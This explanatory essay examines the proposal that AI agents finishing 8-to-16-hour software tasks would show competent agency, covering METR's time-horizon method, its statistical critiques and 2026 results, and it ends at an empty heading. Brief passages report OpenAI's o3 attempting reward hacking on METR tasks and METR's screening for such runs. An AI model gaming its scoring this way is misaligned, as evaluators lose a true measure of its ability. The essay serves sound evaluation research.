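# Day-long software tasks as a test of competent AI agency, and the thresholds forecasters have proposed

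## The proposal: day-long software tasks as the sign of competent agency

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Where a chatbot would suggest a fix for a broken program, an agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. Many of the best-known benchmarks come from software engineering, where a computer can often check the result.

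People use benchmark results to argue about when AI will match or replace human experts. A timeline is a forecast of when this will happen, usually given as probabilities for different years. People with short timelines think it will probably happen within a few years. People who disagree about timelines can watch the same AI system work and keep their opinions, so they look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents and doubted short timelines, said that one crux was whether AI agents could do realistic software tasks that take a skilled person 8 to 16 hours.

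That test measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has AI agents try the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's statistical curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The agent may take much less or much more time than that.

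METR's shortest tasks take a person seconds. In episode 47 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR described one that involves picking, from a few file names, the file likely to contain a password. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could do it. In early 2025 the best agents almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, according to a METR staff member's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), and within weeks a newer model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once each.

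### The argument under "AI 2027"

Wyeth's test grew out of an argument on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, in the spring of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had just published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Wyeth objected in the comments that the scenario treated the obstacles too lightly. In one step, models reason in internal streams of numbers instead of written words. Wyeth thought this would need a breakthrough at least as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody could say how long such a breakthrough would take.

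That is hard to bet on, so Kokotajlo pressed for something firmer. Wyeth predicted that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo expected superhuman autonomous AI coders by then, with a 50% chance that they would arrive by mid-2028. But he wanted a disagreement they could settle before 2027, so he asked whether METR's measurements a year later would show a plateau or at least a fourfold improvement. Wyeth expected a plateau but hesitated, because it was hard to picture a four-hour software task that an agent could not do if it could do one-hour tasks. Wyeth was more confident that there would be no sixteenfold improvement in two years.

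Kokotajlo was pleased at how quickly they had found the crux. He said his timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind METR's trend. Wyeth promised in turn, if the trend continued, to become very worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near.

The numbers are consistent despite the casual tone. Improving four times in one year and sixteen times in two years both mean doubling every six months. The best horizon at the time was about an hour, so a sixteenfold improvement would bring it to about sixteen hours. If Kokotajlo is right, the horizon would then be roughly in the range that Wyeth named a few months later.

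Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, did not accept the crux. Ruthenis could easily imagine the trend continuing for 21 months (three doublings at the seven-month pace METR had reported), until the best model beat METR's 8-hour tests. But Ruthenis expected that the model still would not reliably produce a day's work if it took over a software engineer's job with the information on the engineer's workstation. It might do so in some narrow domains, or once in a while on any task, which Ruthenis thought was probably already true. Ruthenis expected real-world ability to grow too, but more slowly, so that it fell further behind the benchmark.

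### The vending machine and the offer of a test

Wyeth gave the fuller version of the test in mid-2025, under *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between two AI safety researchers identified as Tsvi and Abram. Tsvi argued that AGI within ten years was far from certain, because language models do not come up with ideas the way people do. Abram gave about a 50% chance that a general intelligence able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029.

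Wyeth agreed with Tsvi's conclusion but thought Tsvi had picked the wrong argument for it. There is less room to dispute whether a model gets things done than whether it is creative, and Wyeth said language models were really bad at getting things done. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending-machine business, Claude made such poor decisions that Wyeth thought a high-school student would easily have done better. (Later AI-run businesses have a longer record.) Wyeth also noted that Google's Gemini had finished the video game Pokémon, but with helper software that changed while the model was playing, which Wyeth called cheating.

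Wyeth also made a loose quantitative argument. METR's report had moved Wyeth slightly towards shorter timelines because it showed exponential growth in many domains. But the domains that seemed to need more agency were years behind the others, and self-driving, which seemed to Wyeth to need the most, was improving much more slowly. This might mean that AI gains ability more slowly on tasks that require more agency. And if a single step that an agent cannot do is enough to make a long project fail, progress on whole projects would be slower than exponential, though Wyeth admitted to not having done the maths. Wyeth also chose the examples, and the domains differ in much besides agency. For instance, driving requires vision, and a mistake on the road can do more harm than a failed test.

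Wyeth committed to accepting the short-timelines view at 75% or more if competent agentic behaviour started to appear. Elsewhere in the thread, Wyeth defined "short" as less than ten years, with the most aggressive version at around 2030, and "high confidence" as more than 75%. Wyeth was arguing at the time that even 60% by 2030 was too high, so keeping the commitment would have meant changing sides.

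Another reader suggested that the definition of competent agency should exclude failures with other explanations. A model may lose at Pokémon because it sees badly, or lose money running a vending machine because it is poorly motivated or gives in to customers, even though in some sense it knows better. The reader asked whether an AI would count as a competent agent if it often completed messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week, clearing up ambiguities with whoever set the task and debugging its work as it went.

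Wyeth said yes, but also gave a different figure, saying that time horizons of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough. Wyeth had already offered the "AI 2027" team a bet on it. Nobody had accepted by then, but Wyeth and Kokotajlo later made a bet.

Wyeth and the other reader disagreed about whether automating AI research requires resistance to manipulation. Wyeth thought it did, because an agent has to be hard to fool, especially by its own reasoning. An agent can reason its way to a false conclusion over a long chain of thought. The other reader replied that automating AI research did not clearly require this resistance. A commenter suggested "robust self-verification" as a clearer name for what Wyeth had in mind. Long software tasks demand at least a similar skill, since an agent that never catches its own errors will seldom finish one.

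### What has to be true for the test to work

Wyeth would expect AGI soon if the horizon passed this range. This inference assumes that the benchmark measures what it seems to measure, that success on it shows agency, and that agency of this kind means short timelines. Each assumption had different doubters in 2025.

Wyeth suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion, because companies were tuning their models to benchmarks and test questions were perhaps leaking into the training data. But Wyeth thought METR was good enough at its job that the illusion would show up in its figures before they reached eight hours. Wyeth had another reason to expect the trend to stall somewhere between 4 and 16 hours: tasks that long would require an AI to build a detailed model of the problem, which Wyeth did not think language models could do.

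In *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, Wyeth was already asking how OpenAI's model o3 could look mediocre on one of METR's charts and have the longest horizon on another. One answer was that on a small set of AI research tasks, o3 had often tried reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by a route the task's author did not intend. If METR threw out those runs, o3 would look worse on that set than on the other tasks, where it cheated less. Another answer was that the difference was noise, since the set was small. Either way, a single horizon figure depends on which tasks it includes and how the evaluators treat cheating.

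Ruthenis did not dispute the measurement but denied that success showed agency. When a person can do one task, we can reasonably assume that they can do closely related ones, which is why job interviews work. Benchmarks rely on the same assumption. *A Bear Case*, an essay on why language models may not lead to AGI, argues that this assumption fails for these models. They can be incredibly good at one task and bad at another in the same domain, even where any human who could do the first could do the second.

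Wyeth met a related objection while looking for takers for the bet. Wyeth expected a stall because of what a human would need to do a day-long task. But where a person has to work out a new model of the problem, an AI may be able to retrieve a stored solution to a similar problem and adapt it. Nobody knew whether this would stop working for week-long tasks, for year-long tasks, or not at all. If this is right, tasks in Wyeth's range were a poor test of agency, because a model without any could complete them.

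The reply to both objections is that agents learn from varied practice, so training on many different kinds of task should produce a general skill. A commenter under *A Bear Case* agreed that the ability to stay on track over long stretches of work was what to watch, and thought AI had probably been gaining it for years. Whether varied training produces a general skill is an empirical question that a benchmark of software tasks cannot settle alone, because the dispute is about how agents perform on tasks outside the benchmark.

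Tsvi, Wyeth's ally, rejected using agency to predict when catastrophe would come. Chess programs beat the best humans in the last century by searching through possible moves, and Tsvi counted that as agency of a sort. Tsvi would not have been very surprised to see self-driving cars working soon, or AI managing vending machines, and did not take agency as a strong sign of catastrophe within five years, or its absence as much comfort. Tsvi thought AI still lacked the ability to create new concepts. Wyeth replied that agency at chess differs from agency in the world, which seems right but does not address the point about concepts.

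Abram challenged the same step from the other direction, arguing in the dialogue that AI does not have to improve at everything. If it keeps improving at the abilities that speed up AI research, it can help to fix its other weaknesses later. Someone who believes this can hold short timelines while AI is still hopeless at running a shop. Wyeth answered that serious research probably relies on agency too. Wyeth called this a weak suspicion, but much of the promised 75% depends on it.

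### A week with questions, or a day without

Wyeth answered with a different test from the one the reader described in mid-2025. A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half to five times the length Wyeth named. At a doubling every six or seven months, the trend would take about eight to sixteen months to get from Wyeth's length to a working week.

An agent's ability to ask questions matters more than the length of the task it can complete. It has to notice that an instruction can mean two things, judge whether the difference matters, and ask before it builds the wrong thing. A task with a complete written specification never requires any of this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, reported that AI systems had completed week-long programming tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch, although they still failed the hardest ones.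 Those tasks are fully specified, so an AI can pass the "one week" part of the reader's test without being tested on the rest. Anthropic includes both parts in its description of powerful AI, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, as a system that works for hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary".

The success rates also differ. The reader wrote "often", while a time horizon by default means success half the time. METR (2026) warns against assuming that an AI can be given every task shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated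 ways that take a person longer to fix.

Wyeth also used the word "realistic" without defining it, which matters because code can pass tests without being usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily have used as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. A benchmark that scores code only by running it would have counted such work as a success. Those agents are now old, but a newer agent's higher score on such a benchmark still would not show that its code is usable, because the benchmark does not measure that.

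The choice of tasks can greatly change a horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering) covers tasks on which an agent can quickly and easily check its success as it works. For those that need little new thinking, it forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, and a 90% horizon of hours or days. If a forecaster sets a threshold of "8 to 16 hours" without specifying the tasks and the success rate, it could have been met long ago or still be far off.

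Realistic tasks are also expensive to score. When no program can check the result, a person must, and every new model means more checking. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) suggests keeping the total cost of grading a task close to the cost of timing a human on it. If each grade costs about 5% of that, the budget runs out after roughly 20 grades. The essay proposes that engineers and researchers produce vague tasks as a by-product of their normal work, and that automated judges take over as much of the grading as they can. In 2025 no such collection had the standing of METR's, and the bet Wyeth later made with Kokotajlo depended on METR's published figure, however realistic METR's tasks are.

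## How task length is measured, and what a horizon of 8 to 16 hours means

METR's current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are modeled on single steps of a programmer's work and take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and METR counts each as eight hours.

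*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. One of its example tasks, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out from samples how to convert data files to a new format, then write a script that does it. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

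METR also wants each task to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such work is fairly close to what Wyeth meant by agency.

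### Timing the people and running the agents

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays people to do it. They are professionals in the task's field, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. (Its own staff timed the tasks that take seconds, because the usual set-up adds too much delay.)

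METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, which is four hours. The ordinary average would be five. People's times on the same task vary severalfold, so one very slow person can distort an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. Using ordinary averages would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

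For the RE-Bench tasks, METR instead gives people a fixed eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

When METR has no usable human time for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that this is the case for 29% of the tasks. The share is much higher for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current collection, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Most of what the benchmark can show about day-long tasks therefore depends on experts' estimates of how long those tasks take.

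The agent works alone on each task about six times (eight in the 2025 paper), within limits on time and on how much text it can process. The scoring program marks each run as pass or fail. METR then checks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

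### The curve

METR now has a human time for every task and the share of runs that the agent passed. It fits a logistic curve to these, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. If t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

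When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. It fits the curve against the logarithm of human time, so only the ratio of t to h matters, and going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n to keep large families from dominating the result.

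METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve, by setting P to 0.8 and solving for t:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the current tasks, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. Its true horizon could be well below Wyeth's range or in the middle of it. The top of his range is also the point above which METR now calls its measurements unreliable.

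### A worked example

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were one sixth to one quarter as long as 50% horizons. If the ratio is one fifth, then (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5, so β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the middle of Wyeth's range. Its 80% horizon is then 2 hours 24 minutes. Its success rate on an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + (8/12)^0.86), or about 59%. The same formula gives 44% for a 16-hour task and 26% for a 40-hour one.

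This depends on the slope, which may be flatter for newer models. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long, and a lower β of about 0.6. The table compares the two slopes for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Task length (human time) | Success if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon | Success if it is a tenth |
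|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 59% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 46% |
| 40 hours | 26% | 33% |

The slope hardly matters within Wyeth's range, but outside it, an agent with the flatter curve fails nearly one in five one-hour tasks yet completes a third of week-long ones.

Part of the flatness probably comes from the method. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that short, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An agent can therefore get a shorter 50% horizon by passing more of the short tasks.

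METR also tried giving all models the same slope. Of the curves it tested, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon back at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, though it also puts the 50% horizon closer to eight hours than twelve. A separate re-analysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that the 80% horizon was less than a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of ten leading models, which is consistent with either column of the table. The older slope is still a reasonable guess for 2026 models. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the figures for 40 hours are extrapolations whichever slope is right.

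### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A 50% success rate averages over tasks the agent always passes, tasks it never passes, and tasks it passes sometimes. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always passed about a third of them, never passed another third, and sometimes passed the rest.

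In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if runs were independent, with odds that depended only on the agent and the task's length. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing four times out of four. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With independent runs and the steeper slope in the table, it would be about seven times shorter.

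A user who learns which day-long tasks an agent can do will find it more reliable on those tasks than a 50% success rate suggests, but repeated attempts at the others will often fail.

If an agent has some chance of going wrong in every stretch of work, it will fail more often on longer tasks because they have more stretches, so a higher failure rate on those tasks does not by itself show that its errors pile up. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed in 2025 that this risk was constant for each minute of human work, which would give every agent a half-life. In 2026 Ord concluded from newer analyses that the risk falls as a task goes on. This matters for Wyeth's test because a rising risk would suggest that an agent's errors pile up, while a falling risk would suggest that an agent that gets through the early part of a job usually finishes it.

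Zhao proved that curves of the kind METR fits cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. The risk could be constant within each task but higher for some tasks than for others. The long tasks that the agent passes would then mostly be low-risk ones, so the risk averaged over all tasks would seem to fall with length, even though it does not fall within any single task.

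Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, because they show how much the tasks differ. Using these runs, and several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk, and some evidence of a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the newer data, the evidence of a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with real human times. A rising risk could also mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. Settling this would require running agents on the same task at several lengths. Until then, a long horizon does not show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes or just gets many tasks on which it makes none.

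### A newcomer's hours

METR times people who are new to the task. It suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has the skills but has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project can be much faster.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a few real problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the agents of the time failed at it in all 30 attempts. The agents' results roughly matched what METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, but were worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times.

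If the same ratio held for longer work, 8 to 16 hours for a newcomer would be roughly half an hour to three hours for a maintainer. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, so insiders would probably have a smaller speed advantage on those. But an experienced employee's ordinary day is full of work that needs such knowledge. Eight hours of that work might take a newcomer 40 hours or more, and METR's scale would count it as a week-long task. This is one reason an agent could pass Wyeth's threshold without being able to do a day of a software engineer's work, as Ruthenis predicted.

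Most of the people timed on the tasks attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues thought them much more skilled than the average software engineer. Tasks look shorter as a result, because skilled people finish them faster. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead matters much less for a task that takes all day.

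### Is 50% too low a bar?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objected in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right about most paid work, as METR accepts.

METR responds that horizons at higher success rates are very hard to measure. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faults kept even a perfect agent from scoring above 98%, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. METR also notes that in the 2025 paper the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, and it expects similar trends at higher success rates.

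The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kwa acknowledged, both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent has not got worse at anything.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they apply to tasks of average difficulty for their length. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower an agent's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. An agent with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty may therefore have a much lower chance on one picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the 80% horizon for a randomly picked task at under a minute, while METR's was about 15 minutes.

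Two people who work on METR's statistics replied in the comments that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already accounts for the hard ones. Moss accepted that METR does not calculate the figure for an average task, but was not convinced that its figure was right for a random task either. One of the two had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that Moss had treated rough estimates of human time as measurements, so that errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

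In its own note, METR also leans towards longer 80% horizons. Reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons by up to 100% for recent models, and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%. A forecaster who uses the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon therefore gets a threshold closer to what employers need, but a less certain measurement of whether an agent has met it.

### A small sample of people and tasks

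Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objected that the human times come from a small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. The sample is certainly small, as the 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts for all the tasks longer than about a minute. Some tasks had only one or two successful attempts, and 21 had none.

METR estimates that about 80% of times from single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours based only on an expert's estimate could easily take three hours or 24.

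METR replies that such errors barely affect the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three in some of them does not change the slope much. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the forecast date for any milestone would be one doubling time later, which Kwa and colleagues put at about 0.6 years.

This is a good defence of the doubling time, which was what METR most wanted to measure. It is a much weaker defence of Wyeth's test, which depends on the length of the horizon itself. If measured horizons are twice their true length, an agent measured at 12 hours is really at six, below the 8-to-16-hour range.

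The longest horizons are probably somewhat too long, because task lengths are noisy estimates and the tasks rated longest tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. METR tried capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also added extra random error to the task lengths and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to what they would be with no error. This method would make Opus 4.6's horizon roughly 25 to 40% shorter. METR warns against relying on these figures, and Zhao showed that the technique can over-correct for some kinds of error.

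Another bias makes horizons too short. METR excludes failed human attempts, and on long tasks people often failed more than half the time. If METR had counted a person who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, its estimates of task length would have been longer. METR excluded the failures because many had little to do with the task. For example, its pay scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up quickly and move on to another task. METR has not determined which bias is larger.

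The sample of tasks is a bigger problem than the sample of people, and METR's note calls it the main source of uncertainty. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks on which it did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) raised a similar objection to the original collection, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tasks of one to two hours about 60% of the time, but never passed any of two to four hours. The curve could not fit both results closely, and it put the horizon at 59 minutes. METR has since added tasks, but a day-long horizon now similarly depends on the 31 longest ones.

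### Whether an hour always means the same thing

*The Length of Horizons* questions whether task length is a single quantity across different kinds of work. METR's own results give this doubt some support. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

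Horizons can differ even between sets of software tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of over six minutes on METR's tasks but about 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source programs. Much of the gap came from how the tasks were timed, because the SWE-bench Verified times were guesses at how long an engineer would take after already spending a few hours with the code. But o1, a later model, had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes, than on METR's tasks, at 39. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between success and price, although a job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, and Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

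METR agrees that a horizon is always specific to a particular set of tasks and a particular group of people. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles, likewise treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model. Wyeth limited the test to software, so the gaps between domains do not affect whether an agent passes. They do affect what can be concluded from a pass, because the agent may be far behind at everything else.

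Some critics think METR's measure understates progress. METR holds the agents to a fixed success rate, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same formula to their human attempts, they found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead measuring the task length up to which an AI is as reliable as METR's human testers. By that measure, progress has been much faster.

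This length depends on where two falling curves cross, and if they are almost equally steep, a tiny change in either can move the crossing very far. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was about as steep as the human one, and a follow-up comment, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, reported the resulting horizon, which is about 845,000 years. Kwa and colleagues considered the human success rate artificially low in any case, because people had an incentive to give up early. The comment argued that AI would probably catch up with better-motivated people too, which may be right, but METR's data cannot show it. Still, the proposal corrects a common misreading, since a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent matches people on 12-hour tasks, or that people would pass all of them.

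METR assumes, in fitting its curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results of 26 AIs to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for an AI, and comparing this with how long it took a person. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose by about the same amount with each doubling. An agent therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

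Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's curves that gives every model the same steepness. Most of the gain came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes which agents fall between 8 and 16 hours. They also plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

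METR had already conceded in its research note that human time is a very imperfect measure of difficulty. The consequences could be larger for longer tasks, where nobody has data yet. Agents could go from day-long to week-long tasks with little real improvement if difficulty levels off again beyond a day, or stay near 16 hours for a long time while still getting better if it rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line relating difficulty to task length stays straight.

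## What was measured when models passed the 8-to-16-hour range

On METR's benchmark, AI agents entered Wyeth's range in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. They reached the top of the range in May, when METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. There is good evidence that the best agents passed eight hours in the first half of 2026, but it is much harder to say how far past they got, because METR was running out of tasks that they failed.

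### The January 2026 tasks

METR had rebuilt its task collection only weeks earlier. The old collection had 170 tasks, 14 of which took a person eight hours or more. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. The new collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

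Adding more long tasks lowered the upper ends of the intervals. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval that went up to about 21 hours. On the new tasks, the interval went up to about 12 hours.

The new tasks also changed some models' measured time horizons substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also switched to different software for running the agents, but it found that most of the changes came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. A model near the edge of Wyeth's range could therefore move in or out of it the next time METR revises its tasks, even if the model stays the same.

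Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. Since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days on the new tasks and every 109 days on the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models to calculate it.

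### Claude Opus 4.6

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. According to Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI*, the first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval that went up to 98 hours, more than two working weeks. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. In a logistic fit, it usually makes the curve flatter. If an agent passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty would overestimate the horizon. The correction lowered the estimate by about a sixth, which is small compared with the width of the interval. Opus 4.6 stayed inside Wyeth's range.

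The corrected figure was still twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, did not think anyone could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artifact. He quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The results on individual tasks do not depend on a fitted curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four of those reliably. It therefore solved ten only some of the time and never solved the other five. If it had six attempts at each task, as is usual for METR, and "reliably" means every time, its average success rate on these tasks was between about 30% and 65%. That is consistent with a horizon of about 12 hours, but also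 with one a good deal shorter or longer. Whatever the horizon, the results show that an agent could complete some day-long software tasks.

### Why the upper end of the interval is so high

A task is most informative when the agent might pass or fail it. If the agent nearly always passes, METR learns only that the horizon is probably longer than that task. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval depended mostly on the few long tasks that it failed at least some of the time. The benchmark is saturated when too few tasks like these are left to tell the best models apart.

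A simplified example shows how quickly the measurement degrades. Suppose that all 31 of METR's long tasks took a person exactly 16 hours, and that the agent's curve had the flatter of the two slopes in the earlier worked example. METR's formula then predicts these results:

| True 50% horizon | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 |
| 66 hours | 22 |
| 270 hours | 26 |
| 1,000 hours | 29 |

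In the example, an agent with a 66-hour horizon gets eight more passes than one with a 12-hour horizon. An agent with a 1,000-hour horizon gets only about two or three more than one with a 270-hour horizon, and that difference could easily be luck. The real suite is less reliable than the example, because the lengths of most of its long tasks are expert estimates and some of its tasks resemble one another.

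The lower bound is easier to estimate. An agent whose true horizon was two hours would fail many tasks of four to eight hours, and METR has enough of those tasks to detect the failures. As a result, the intervals extend further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.5, the lower bound is the estimate divided by 1.9, and the upper bound is the estimate multiplied by 2.3. For Opus 4.6, the factors are 2.3 and 5.5.

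METR had expected this problem. When it released the current suite in January, it wrote that the newest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated" and called for longer tasks. Doubling the number of long tasks had delayed saturation by perhaps a few months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

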